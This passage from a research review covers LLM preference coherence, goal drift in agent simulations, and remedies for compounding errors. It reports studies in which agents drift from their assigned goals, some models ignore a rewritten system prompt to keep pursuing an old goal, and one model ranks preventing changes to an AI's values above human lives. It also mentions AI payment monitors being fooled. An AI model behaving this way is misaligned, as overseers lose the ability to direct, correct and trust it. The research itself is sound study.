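If an agent prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. Otherwise its choices form a cycle in which it prefers the improved A to A, A to B, and B to the improved A.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this with statements from the *Utility Engineering* study. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three better and three worse versions of each statement, making a ladder of seven. People and GPT-5.5 checked the ladders, and 100 remained. The model being tested then chose between each version and each of the same 30 other statements, with 20 trials per pair. The researchers checked whether its preference for a ladder statement over any of the 30 ever fell as the ladder statement improved.

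On average across 16 model configurations, it never fell in 59.5% of cases. The best result was 80.1%, for Opus 4.6 with reasoning. The models could identify the better of two versions of the same statement, choosing it 97.3% of the time, but they didn't apply that judgement consistently when comparing those versions with other statements.

In the GPT-5.4 family, reasoning helped more than size did.

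| GPT-5.4 model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning isn't a general cure, though. It lowered the score of another model, GLM-4.5, from 79.5% to 70.7%.

A model fails the test if its preference dips even slightly at a single point, such as from 50% to 48%. Most dips were small, and the best-fitting curve without dips still explained 93% of the variation on average. But a model passes if it always chooses the rival statement, however good the ladder statement becomes. Opus 4.6 with reasoning passed in 80.1% of cases but showed a statistically clear upward trend in only 58.0%, so at least 22% of its cases passed without one. The scores are therefore a poor basis for ranking models, but they show that a utility function can fit most of a model's choices without revealing contradictions among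 closely related ones.

Failure rates also varied by subject. Without reasoning, the models passed 68% of cases about life and species but only 38% of those about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training data, which are deeper on subjects such as freedom and religion.

### Changing the task around the choice

An agent usually makes choices while doing a larger task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested whether the task affects the choices. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared 50 events while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task.

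The broad ranking of events hardly changed between tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96 between rankings from two different tasks. But 60.8% of the events had a significantly different rank in at least one pair of tasks. For six of seven world regions, preventing a change to an AI's values outranked preventing one human death when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay. The same was true for two regions when it was writing the video script and for none in the other tasks.

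The relative values of events also changed between tasks. For the median pair of events, the highest of the five ratios between their utilities was 2.47 times the lowest. Comparing the extremes exaggerates the typical difference. Between two tasks, the ratio usually changed by a factor of about 1.55. Mazeika and colleagues calculated their exchange rates differently, so neither factor applies directly to the trade between American and Japanese lives.

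Rewording the prompt mattered much less than changing the task. In a related experiment, Llama 3.3 70B ranked countries on qualities such as culture and democracy. Changing the task made a significant difference in 37% of comparisons, while paraphrasing did so in 10% and changing the temperature in 5%. Earlier studies had mainly tested superficial changes like the last two, so they could easily have overestimated how stable the preferences were.

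These shifts may not be contradictions. A person might argue differently in a school essay and on Reddit because the readers differ, without having changed their mind. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in its estimate of what the user wants. Either way, someone who relies on an agent can't be confident that preferences measured without a task will predict its behaviour during one.

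### Preferred rewards don't improve the work

A goal should affect what an agent does as well as what it says it prefers. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* by offering models rewards. They first fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and the utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If its entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked high or low.

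Three AI judges compared the entries without knowing the rewards. They preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time (95% interval 48.7% to 53.6%), which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better work. When the prompt urged a model to make a strong effort, the judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time.

The two rewards may have been too similar, though. In three of the four categories, both outcomes involved saving lives, and only the religion, nationality or animal species differed. When Zhou and Ackerman offered to fund something harmful, the model's work got worse and won 40.5% of comparisons with work done for no stated cause. So consequences can affect how well a model works, but a fitted ranking of good outcomes doesn't predict the effect.

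### Goal drift in long runs

All these tests measure whether a model's choices fit one goal. In practice, an agent usually gets its goal from a user or developer, so we can also check whether the agent keeps to that goal. Goal drift occurs when an agent moves away from its assigned goal during a run. It differs from the breakdowns in *Vending-Bench*, where agents often stopped doing anything useful, because a drifting agent may pursue another goal competently.

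In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured goal drift in a simulated investment fund. The agent's goal, set in the system prompt that contains its standing instructions, was either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each quarter, the agent received news and prices and bought or sold shares. The simulation divided the shares into two groups, one for each goal, so that no purchase could serve both.

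The researchers then pressured the agent with news articles praising more successful competitors and emails in which clients and staff complained about the fund's direction. Nobody directly told the agent to change its goal.

Drift through action compares two shares of the available budget: the share that goes into investments matching the goal in a run without pressure, φ_b, and the same share in the test run, φ_e. The score is

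φ_b − φ_e

or 0 if this is negative. An agent that invests 80% of its budget correctly without pressure and 60% with it scores 0.2. Drift through inaction applies after a planned change of goal, and measures how much more of the wrong shares the agent still holds at the end than it would in a normal run.

Arike and colleagues tested four models from 2024. When the prompt simply stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for low emissions. When the prompt added that this was the agent's only goal, most of the drift disappeared. Some of the drift may therefore have been a reasonable reading of vague instructions, since a fund manager might well consider clients' complaints.

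Changing goals partway through was harder. In these runs, the agent had to make money until the fund reached a certain size, then switch to reducing emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted through action in 240 runs, even after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens. All the models drifted more through inaction, as they were more likely to keep old shares that no longer suited the goal than to buy new unsuitable ones.

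The researchers ran two experiments to find the cause of the drift. When they replaced the profit phase with meaningless filler of the same length, drift was much lower, so distance from the original instructions explains little. When they kept the messages to the agent but replaced its responses with random text, drift increased with the number of random responses. Arike and colleagues infer that agents tend to continue the pattern of their earlier behaviour, though they call this evidence only suggestive. An agent that copies random text can't trade at all and gets the maximum drift score, so a high score in this experiment can reflect a lost ability rather than a changed goal.

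### Drift inherited from another agent

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their score looks at the agent's holdings at each step, so an agent can return to zero by correcting its course. If S is the amount in shares that suit the goal, M is the amount in shares that don't, and B is the total budget, then

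drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (S − M) / B

An agent with 70% of its money in the right shares and 30% in the wrong ones scores 0.3.

The newer models showed almost no drift over 30 steps of pressure. They then took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. The instructions still stated the original goal, but the context now contained 30 steps of another model's mistakes. Qwen3-235B and the version of Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning mostly continued to deviate from the original goal. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually recognised that goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

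This resembles the harm that wrong drafts do to reasoning models, but here the inherited error is about the aim of the work. However, all the takeovers continued the same GPT-4o mini run, and each model had only ten attempts. Results from a second simulation, in which agents decided the order of patients in an emergency room, suggested that the effect of inherited context depends heavily on the setting.

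A model's own history can have the same influence. When Menon and colleagues rewrote the system prompt after 15 steps to reverse the goal, Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept pursuing the old one, while the GPT and Gemini models switched at once. The agents that ignored the new instructions behaved very coherently in the usual sense of the word, but they pursued the wrong goal.

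### Some goal fits any behaviour

The main objection to all these indices is that some goal always fits an agent's choices. Ajayi and colleagues note that philosophers often consider such representations too easy to construct to be informative. The simplest case is a utility function that gives every option the same value. An agent with that function is indifferent between all options, so no choice can contradict it. Afriat's theorem restricts which choices fit a goal only because it excludes this function by requiring that more goods are always better.

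In a more general version, the agent can care about the whole history of events. If the history that actually happened has a value of 1 and every other possible history has a value of 0, then the agent maximised its utility, whatever it did. The trader's victim, for example, may have wanted to exchange C for B, B for A and A for C, and to pay a penny each time. The purchases alone don't rule out that the shopper in the worked example wanted (4, 2) on Monday and (2, 4) on Tuesday.

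The objection holds against the bare claim that an agent "has a utility function", which is uninformative because it is true of any agent. It is weaker against practical tests, because researchers specify in advance what counts as the same option and which goals are allowed. A budget test assumes that a bundle is the same on Monday and Tuesday, and that more is better. Ajayi and colleagues specify which version of a statement is better, and in the fund simulation the only goal allowed is the assigned one. Behaviour can then violate these assumptions, and an index can measure by how much.

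Such tests can also make predictions. A utility function fitted to half of a model's choices may be wrong about the other half, whereas one built from the complete history can't be wrong, because it describes each choice only after the agent has made it.

When researchers fix the goals in advance, a bad score may reflect their assumptions. An agent that divided every budget equally between profitable and low-emission shares would score 0.5 for drift every quarter under Menon and colleagues' formula. It would be disobeying its instructions, but a single stable compromise would explain all its choices.

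## What stops errors from compounding?

A remedy can make mistakes rarer, easier to notice or easier to undo. A simple model from Wang and colleagues helps compare these effects. A run starts on track and has a 3% chance of going off track at each step. Once off track, it has a 5% chance per step of failing for good, and some chance of a repair that puts it back on track. The percentages are illustrative.

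| Chance of a mistake per step | Chance of repair per step | Runs not yet lost after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0 | 11% |
| 1.5% | 0 | 31% |
| 3% | 5% | 31% |
| 3% | 25% | 64% |
| 1.5% | 25% | 79% |

(The last column includes runs that are off track but still repairable.)

In this example, a 5% chance of repair per step helps as much as halving the error rate. A repair requires both noticing the mistake and undoing it, so noticing every mistake doesn't help an agent that can't undo any. An agent with a 50% chance of noticing a mistake and a 50% chance of then undoing it has a 25% chance of repair, as in the fourth row.

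### Voting on very small steps

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) lowered the error rate enough for a language model to take more than a million dependent steps without a mistake. The task was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 disks takes 1,048,575 (2²⁰ − 1) moves. In earlier tests, leading models could usually write out the solution for five or six disks (at most 63 moves), but their success rate dropped to zero as more disks were added.

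Meyerson and colleagues made a separate call to the model for every move. The prompt contained a strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model had to return the next move and the resulting position. The prompt left out the rest of the history, so a long record of mistakes couldn't make new ones more likely. The error rate per move stayed about the same as the number of disks grew.

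The software asked for each move repeatedly until one answer had three more votes than any other. It discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, without trying to repair it. About one in a thousand short answers was wrong, compared with about one in ten answers of more than about 700 tokens.

Few answers were that long, so discarding them hardly changed the average error rate. Discarding them mattered more than that small change suggests, because errors tended to occur on the same moves. If errors were independent, the first two votes would both be wrong on only one or two of the million moves. Both were wrong much more often when the software accepted long answers and repaired malformed ones.

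### The error left after a vote

Suppose only two answers are in play, and each vote goes to the right one with probability p. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer ahead by k. If we swap every right vote for a wrong one and every wrong vote for a right one, we get a sequence that ends with the wrong answer ahead by k. The original sequence has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as its mirror image. This ratio is the same for every such pair, so it also gives the overall odds that the right answer wins. The chance that the wrong answer wins is therefore

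1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))^k)

If p is 0.99, the odds on a single vote are 99 to 1. With a required lead of 3, they rise to 99³ to 1, or 970,299 to 1.

| Required lead | Average votes per step | Chance of a wrong step | Success over a million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 1 | 1 in 100 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1 in 9,802 | practically 0 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 1 in 970,300 | 36% |
| 4 | 4.1 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

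About one extra vote per step raises the chance of a perfect run from 36% to 99%. The model in the experiment, GPT-4.1 mini, was more accurate than this calculation assumes, so a lead of 3 votes was enough. The required lead grows only logarithmically with the number of steps. The formula slightly underestimates the chance of success because it assumes that all wrong votes go to the same answer.

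The steps have to be small, though. If each call had to produce 1,000 moves at 99% accuracy per move, an answer would be completely right only about once in 23,000 attempts, and the software would rarely receive two identical answers. By Meyerson and colleagues' cost formula, reaching the same reliability would cost about 17,000 times as much as with one move per call. With 100 moves per call, it would cost about twice as much as with one.

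### What voting needs

Voting needs a task that somebody has already divided into steps. In this puzzle, the model needs only the position of the disks and the previous move to apply the strategy. An agent looking for a software bug has no list of steps, and its next step may depend on something it read an hour ago. Meyerson and colleagues also tried letting agents propose and vote on ways to divide a task, with promising early results on multiplying large numbers.

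A program must also be able to tell whether two answers agree. This is easy for moves in a puzzle but harder for emails, because two drafts can make the same point in different words.

Finally, the right answer has to be the most common one at every step. If each vote at a step has only a 40% chance of being right, requiring a lead of 3 votes raises the error rate there from 60% to 77%, and a larger lead raises it further. This happens when agents share an error. GPT-4.1 mini answered the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves twice and never got the same move wrong both times. Even so, one move in the full run needed 18 rounds of voting, for no obvious reason.

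Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short conventional program can solve the Tower of Hanoi perfectly. They chose the puzzle to test whether a model can carry out a known plan, so their result is weak evidence about tasks where the agent has to find the plan.

### Noticing a mistake

The simplest check is to have the agent review its own work, but this is unreliable without outside information. Chen and colleagues cite a comparison of three older models in which the weakest, GPT-3.5, corrected 26.8% of its own errors and the strongest corrected 16.7%. One proposed explanation is that a stronger model's remaining errors are deeper in its reasoning. Models correct errors better when they have something to check against, such as several candidate answers.

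Tests provide outside information, which probably helps explain why coding agents recover so often. But a test detects only the errors it covers. Chen and colleagues cite a manual inspection of successful SWE-bench patches in which 31% had passed only because the tests were too weak.

Agents also notice some errors much more easily than others. In a study that Wang and colleagues cite, agents flagged 91% of tool faults that produced an explicit error but only 59% of those that returned a plausible wrong value. Another benchmark started agents in 2,250 desktop sessions where something had already gone wrong, and no agent recognised the error in more than 44% of them.

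A separate model could read the run instead, but the six leading models that Rahman and colleagues tested on TRAVERSE usually failed to identify the exact step where the first mistake occurred in coding and terminal runs.

| | Coding | Terminal tasks | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact step found, worst to best judge | 7% to 27% | 23% to 32% | 37% to 63% |
| Within three steps, best judge | 49% | 54% | 84% |
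| Detecting any mistake, best judge (F1) | 70% | 88% | 80% |
| Flagging every run (F1) | 68% | 86% | 54% |

The F1 score combines two shares: how many of the flagged runs contain a mistake, and how many of the runs with a mistake get flagged. Rahman and colleagues conclude from these scores that detecting a mistake is much easier than locating it. The last row, calculated from the make-up of the benchmark, gives reason to doubt this. About half of the coding runs and three quarters of the terminal runs contain a mistake, so a judge that flagged every run would do almost as well as the best model. The judges did clearly better than that only on the biology runs, which average about ten steps.

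The judges also made different kinds of errors. GPT-5.5 flagged 82% of the coding runs that contained a mistake, but two in five of its warnings were false. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged only 32% of those runs.

### Training a small model to find mistakes

Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a model with only 4 billion parameters, for this job. They used 1,904 labelled coding and terminal runs. A larger model wrote an explanation for each label, and Scout first learned to reproduce these explanations. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for verdicts that matched the labels.

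Most steps are correct, so a model that approves every step is usually right, and the reward had to rule out that shortcut. Rahman and colleagues multiplied the share of correct steps the model recognised by the share of wrong steps it recognised. On a run with mistakes, approving everything therefore scores 0, whereas averaging the two shares would give it 0.5. A model that recognises 90% of the correct steps and half of the wrong ones scores 0.45. They added a smaller reward for judging the whole run correctly, so that Scout could learn something before it had found any mistakes.

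Scout located the first mistake in runs outside its training data better than the much larger judges did. The skill also carried over to biology, although Scout had not trained on any biology runs.

Scout can also choose among several runs of the same task. It estimates the probability that each run is correct, and the software keeps the run with the highest estimate. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, it chose from an average of five runs per task.

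| Selection method | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.8% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash chooses | 80.9% | 77.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro chooses | 84.3% | 75.8% |
| Scout chooses | 90.2% | 78.0% |

The gain on Terminal-Bench is seven or eight tasks out of 89. On SWE-bench it is much smaller, and another agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash, reached 76.8% with single attempts.

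Choosing among runs requires several complete runs from the same starting point. A benchmark can give each run its own copy of a computer, but five attempts to refund a real customer could produce five refunds before Scout picks the best attempt. Selection also can't help if every attempt fails.

Rahman and colleagues suggest that a verifier could instead monitor a run in progress and stop it at the first mistake. They tested Scout only on finished runs, and false alarms could be a serious problem in live use. About 4% of the steps in their coding runs were wrong. A verifier that was 90% accurate on both correct and wrong steps would raise justified alarms on about 4% of all steps and false alarms on about 10%, so about seven in ten alarms would be false.

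### What a checker reads

A checker also needs access to evidence the agent ignored or never saw. Wang and colleagues judged that a checker with this evidence could have caught the problem in 70 of their 95 failed runs, although they didn't rerun any. They also cite a study of AI monitors that approve payments, in which every reliable way to fool them used a source of evidence that the monitors shared. Counting independent sources instead of the monitors' votes blocked 0.9% of correct payments, compared with 7.4% for the best voting rule at the same level of safety.

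Human reviewers have similar limits. In a study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent, participants were confident but missed defects that caused no visible error. Their general checks produced no evidence about those defects.

### Going back to a checkpoint

The effects of a mistake may still be in the agent's context and files after someone has found it. Rollback can remove them by returning the run to an earlier checkpoint, which is a saved copy of its state. In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system that saves the agent's context and records changes to its working files every time the model makes a decision. If the agent gets stuck, it can choose an earlier checkpoint and write a note about what it has learned, such as an explanation it has ruled out. The software then reverses later edits, restores deleted files, removes new ones, and returns the context to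 the same point with the note added.

A rollback has to restore the agent's context and its files to the same earlier point. If it restored only the files, the context would still include edits that no longer existed.

Zhuang and colleagues tested the system on 82 engineering tasks, each with an ordered list of requirements hidden from the agent. After each submission, a program told the agent the first requirement it had not met. They compared four strategies, using GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini:

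- continue from the current state
- start again from the beginning, with notes from earlier attempts
- continue, while a second model blocks actions that look unsafe
- roll back to a checkpoint

Agents using rollback solved the most tasks with both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. Agents that simply continued were the first to stop making progress, and ended up solving 62% of the tasks with GPT-5.4 and 34% with GPT-5.4 mini. Blocking unsafe actions made GPT-5.4 markedly worse but hardly affected GPT-5.4 mini.

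These results mainly concern undoing mistakes, because the benchmark alerted agents when something was wrong. In ordinary work, an agent might not know it should go back.

A restore also brings back anything that was already wrong at the checkpoint. An agent that misunderstands the task at step 2 and returns from step 30 to step 10 still has the misunderstanding and may well repeat the failure. This is the main reason Wang and colleagues judged that a restore would have been enough in only 35 of their 95 failed runs. A note can help if it identifies the false assumption, but the agent writes the note and may blame something else. It is safer to restart from a midpoint that somebody has verified, as Zhao did in the arithmetic experiments.

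### Payments and other outside effects

AgentRewind restores only the files in the agent's workspace, so it can't take back an email or cancel an order. In the run that renamed a chat account, restoring the agent's own state would have left the account under its false name.

Rollback can cause an agent to repeat an action. Suppose an agent pays a supplier £500 at step 20 and later returns to step 15 because of an unrelated mistake. Its restored context contains no record of the payment, so it may pay again.

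Ordinary software prevents this with an idempotency key, a unique label attached to each request. If the server receives the same key twice, it carries out the request only once. But a restored agent writes its request again, perhaps with a different description of the payment. If the software calculates the key from the text of the request, a different description produces a new key, and the server treats the request as a second payment. Wang and colleagues cite a security study of five agent frameworks that demonstrated a double payment after a rollback.

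Duplicates also occur without any rollback, because a request can succeed even if the reply is lost. In one benchmark that Wang and colleagues cite, simply retrying after a lost confirmation repeated the outside effect in 53% of trials. In another, attaching a key to every request lowered the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%.

A harness can record an agent's external actions and their results, and keep that record through a rollback. If the agent then repeats a request, the harness can return the recorded result instead of resending it. The harness can also hold outgoing actions until a check approves them, provided the agent doesn't need the reply for its next step. If an action can't be held and turns out to be wrong, the agent may have to compensate for it, for example by requesting a refund, and that can fail too.

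### Training agents to recover

Training can also make agents better at recovering from mistakes without help. *ReflectPO* (Li and Cai, 2026) measured how often a small model, Qwen3-8B, recovered before any such training. The model used tools in two benchmarks, including simulated customer service, and another model identified its errors. About 84% of the runs contained an error. The agent later repaired 18.7% of its wrong steps. It corrected every error in 14.2% of the runs that had any, but in only 3.4% of such runs in the customer-service benchmark.

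The training method works as follows.

1. The agent attempts each task several times, while software saves the state of the environment after each action.
2. A program looks for points where runs with identical histories split and ended differently. It also looks for loops, in which the agent repeats the same actions and gets the same responses.
3. A stronger model compares a poor run with a better one, or reads the loop, and writes a hint.
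4. The software restores the poor run to a point after the suspected mistake and adds the hint, and the agent continues to the end.
5. Training makes the agent's new actions more likely if the result improved, and less likely if it got worse.

The strength of the last adjustment depends on

(new reward − original reward) / σ

limited to the range from −1 to 1. Here σ measures how much rewards typically change when runs split. The training step leaves the hint out of the context, so the agent learns to recover without one.

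Unlike AgentRewind, ReflectPO deliberately leaves the mistake in place so that the agent practises dealing with it. It trains on situations that the agent's own mistakes create, as DAgger does, but learns from the final result instead of an expert's corrections. ReflectPO outperformed several other training methods in most areas of the two benchmarks and had the best average result.

*Replan for Error Recovery* (2026) reports similar progress for models that see and act in an environment, as robots do. Training them to revise their plans after errors roughly doubled one measure of success, from 11.7% to 23.3% on tasks with at most ten subtasks and from 9.6% to 18.5% on longer ones.

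Both results are promising, but they come from benchmarks and leave most of the problem unsolved. ReflectPO also needs an environment that software can save and restore thousands of times, which is possible in a simulated shop but not with real customers.

### Costs and conditions of use

The best way to stop errors from compounding depends mainly on whether a mistake can be undone. An irreversible action has to be checked beforehand, while mistakes in a draft or a local file can be fixed later.

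| Remedy | What it improves | Added cost | Conditions of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting on small steps | Error rate | About 3 to 4 calls per step at 99% accuracy | Known steps, answers a program can compare, few shared errors |
| Tests | Noticing | Writing and running the tests | Requirements that a program can check |
| Choosing among runs with a verifier | Noticing | Several complete runs, plus reading them | A separate environment for each run, and at least one success |
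| Human review | Noticing | People's time | Enough attention, and evidence aimed at likely defects |
| Checkpoint and rollback | Undoing | Storage, delay and repeated work | A checkpoint from before the mistake that covers everything it affected |
| Records of outside effects, with request keys | Avoiding duplicates | Record-keeping and support from the outside service | Complete records, and keys that stay the same after a restore |
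| Training for recovery | Noticing and undoing | Many practice runs and, in ReflectPO, a stronger model to write hints | A resettable training environment and mistakes that are still repairable |
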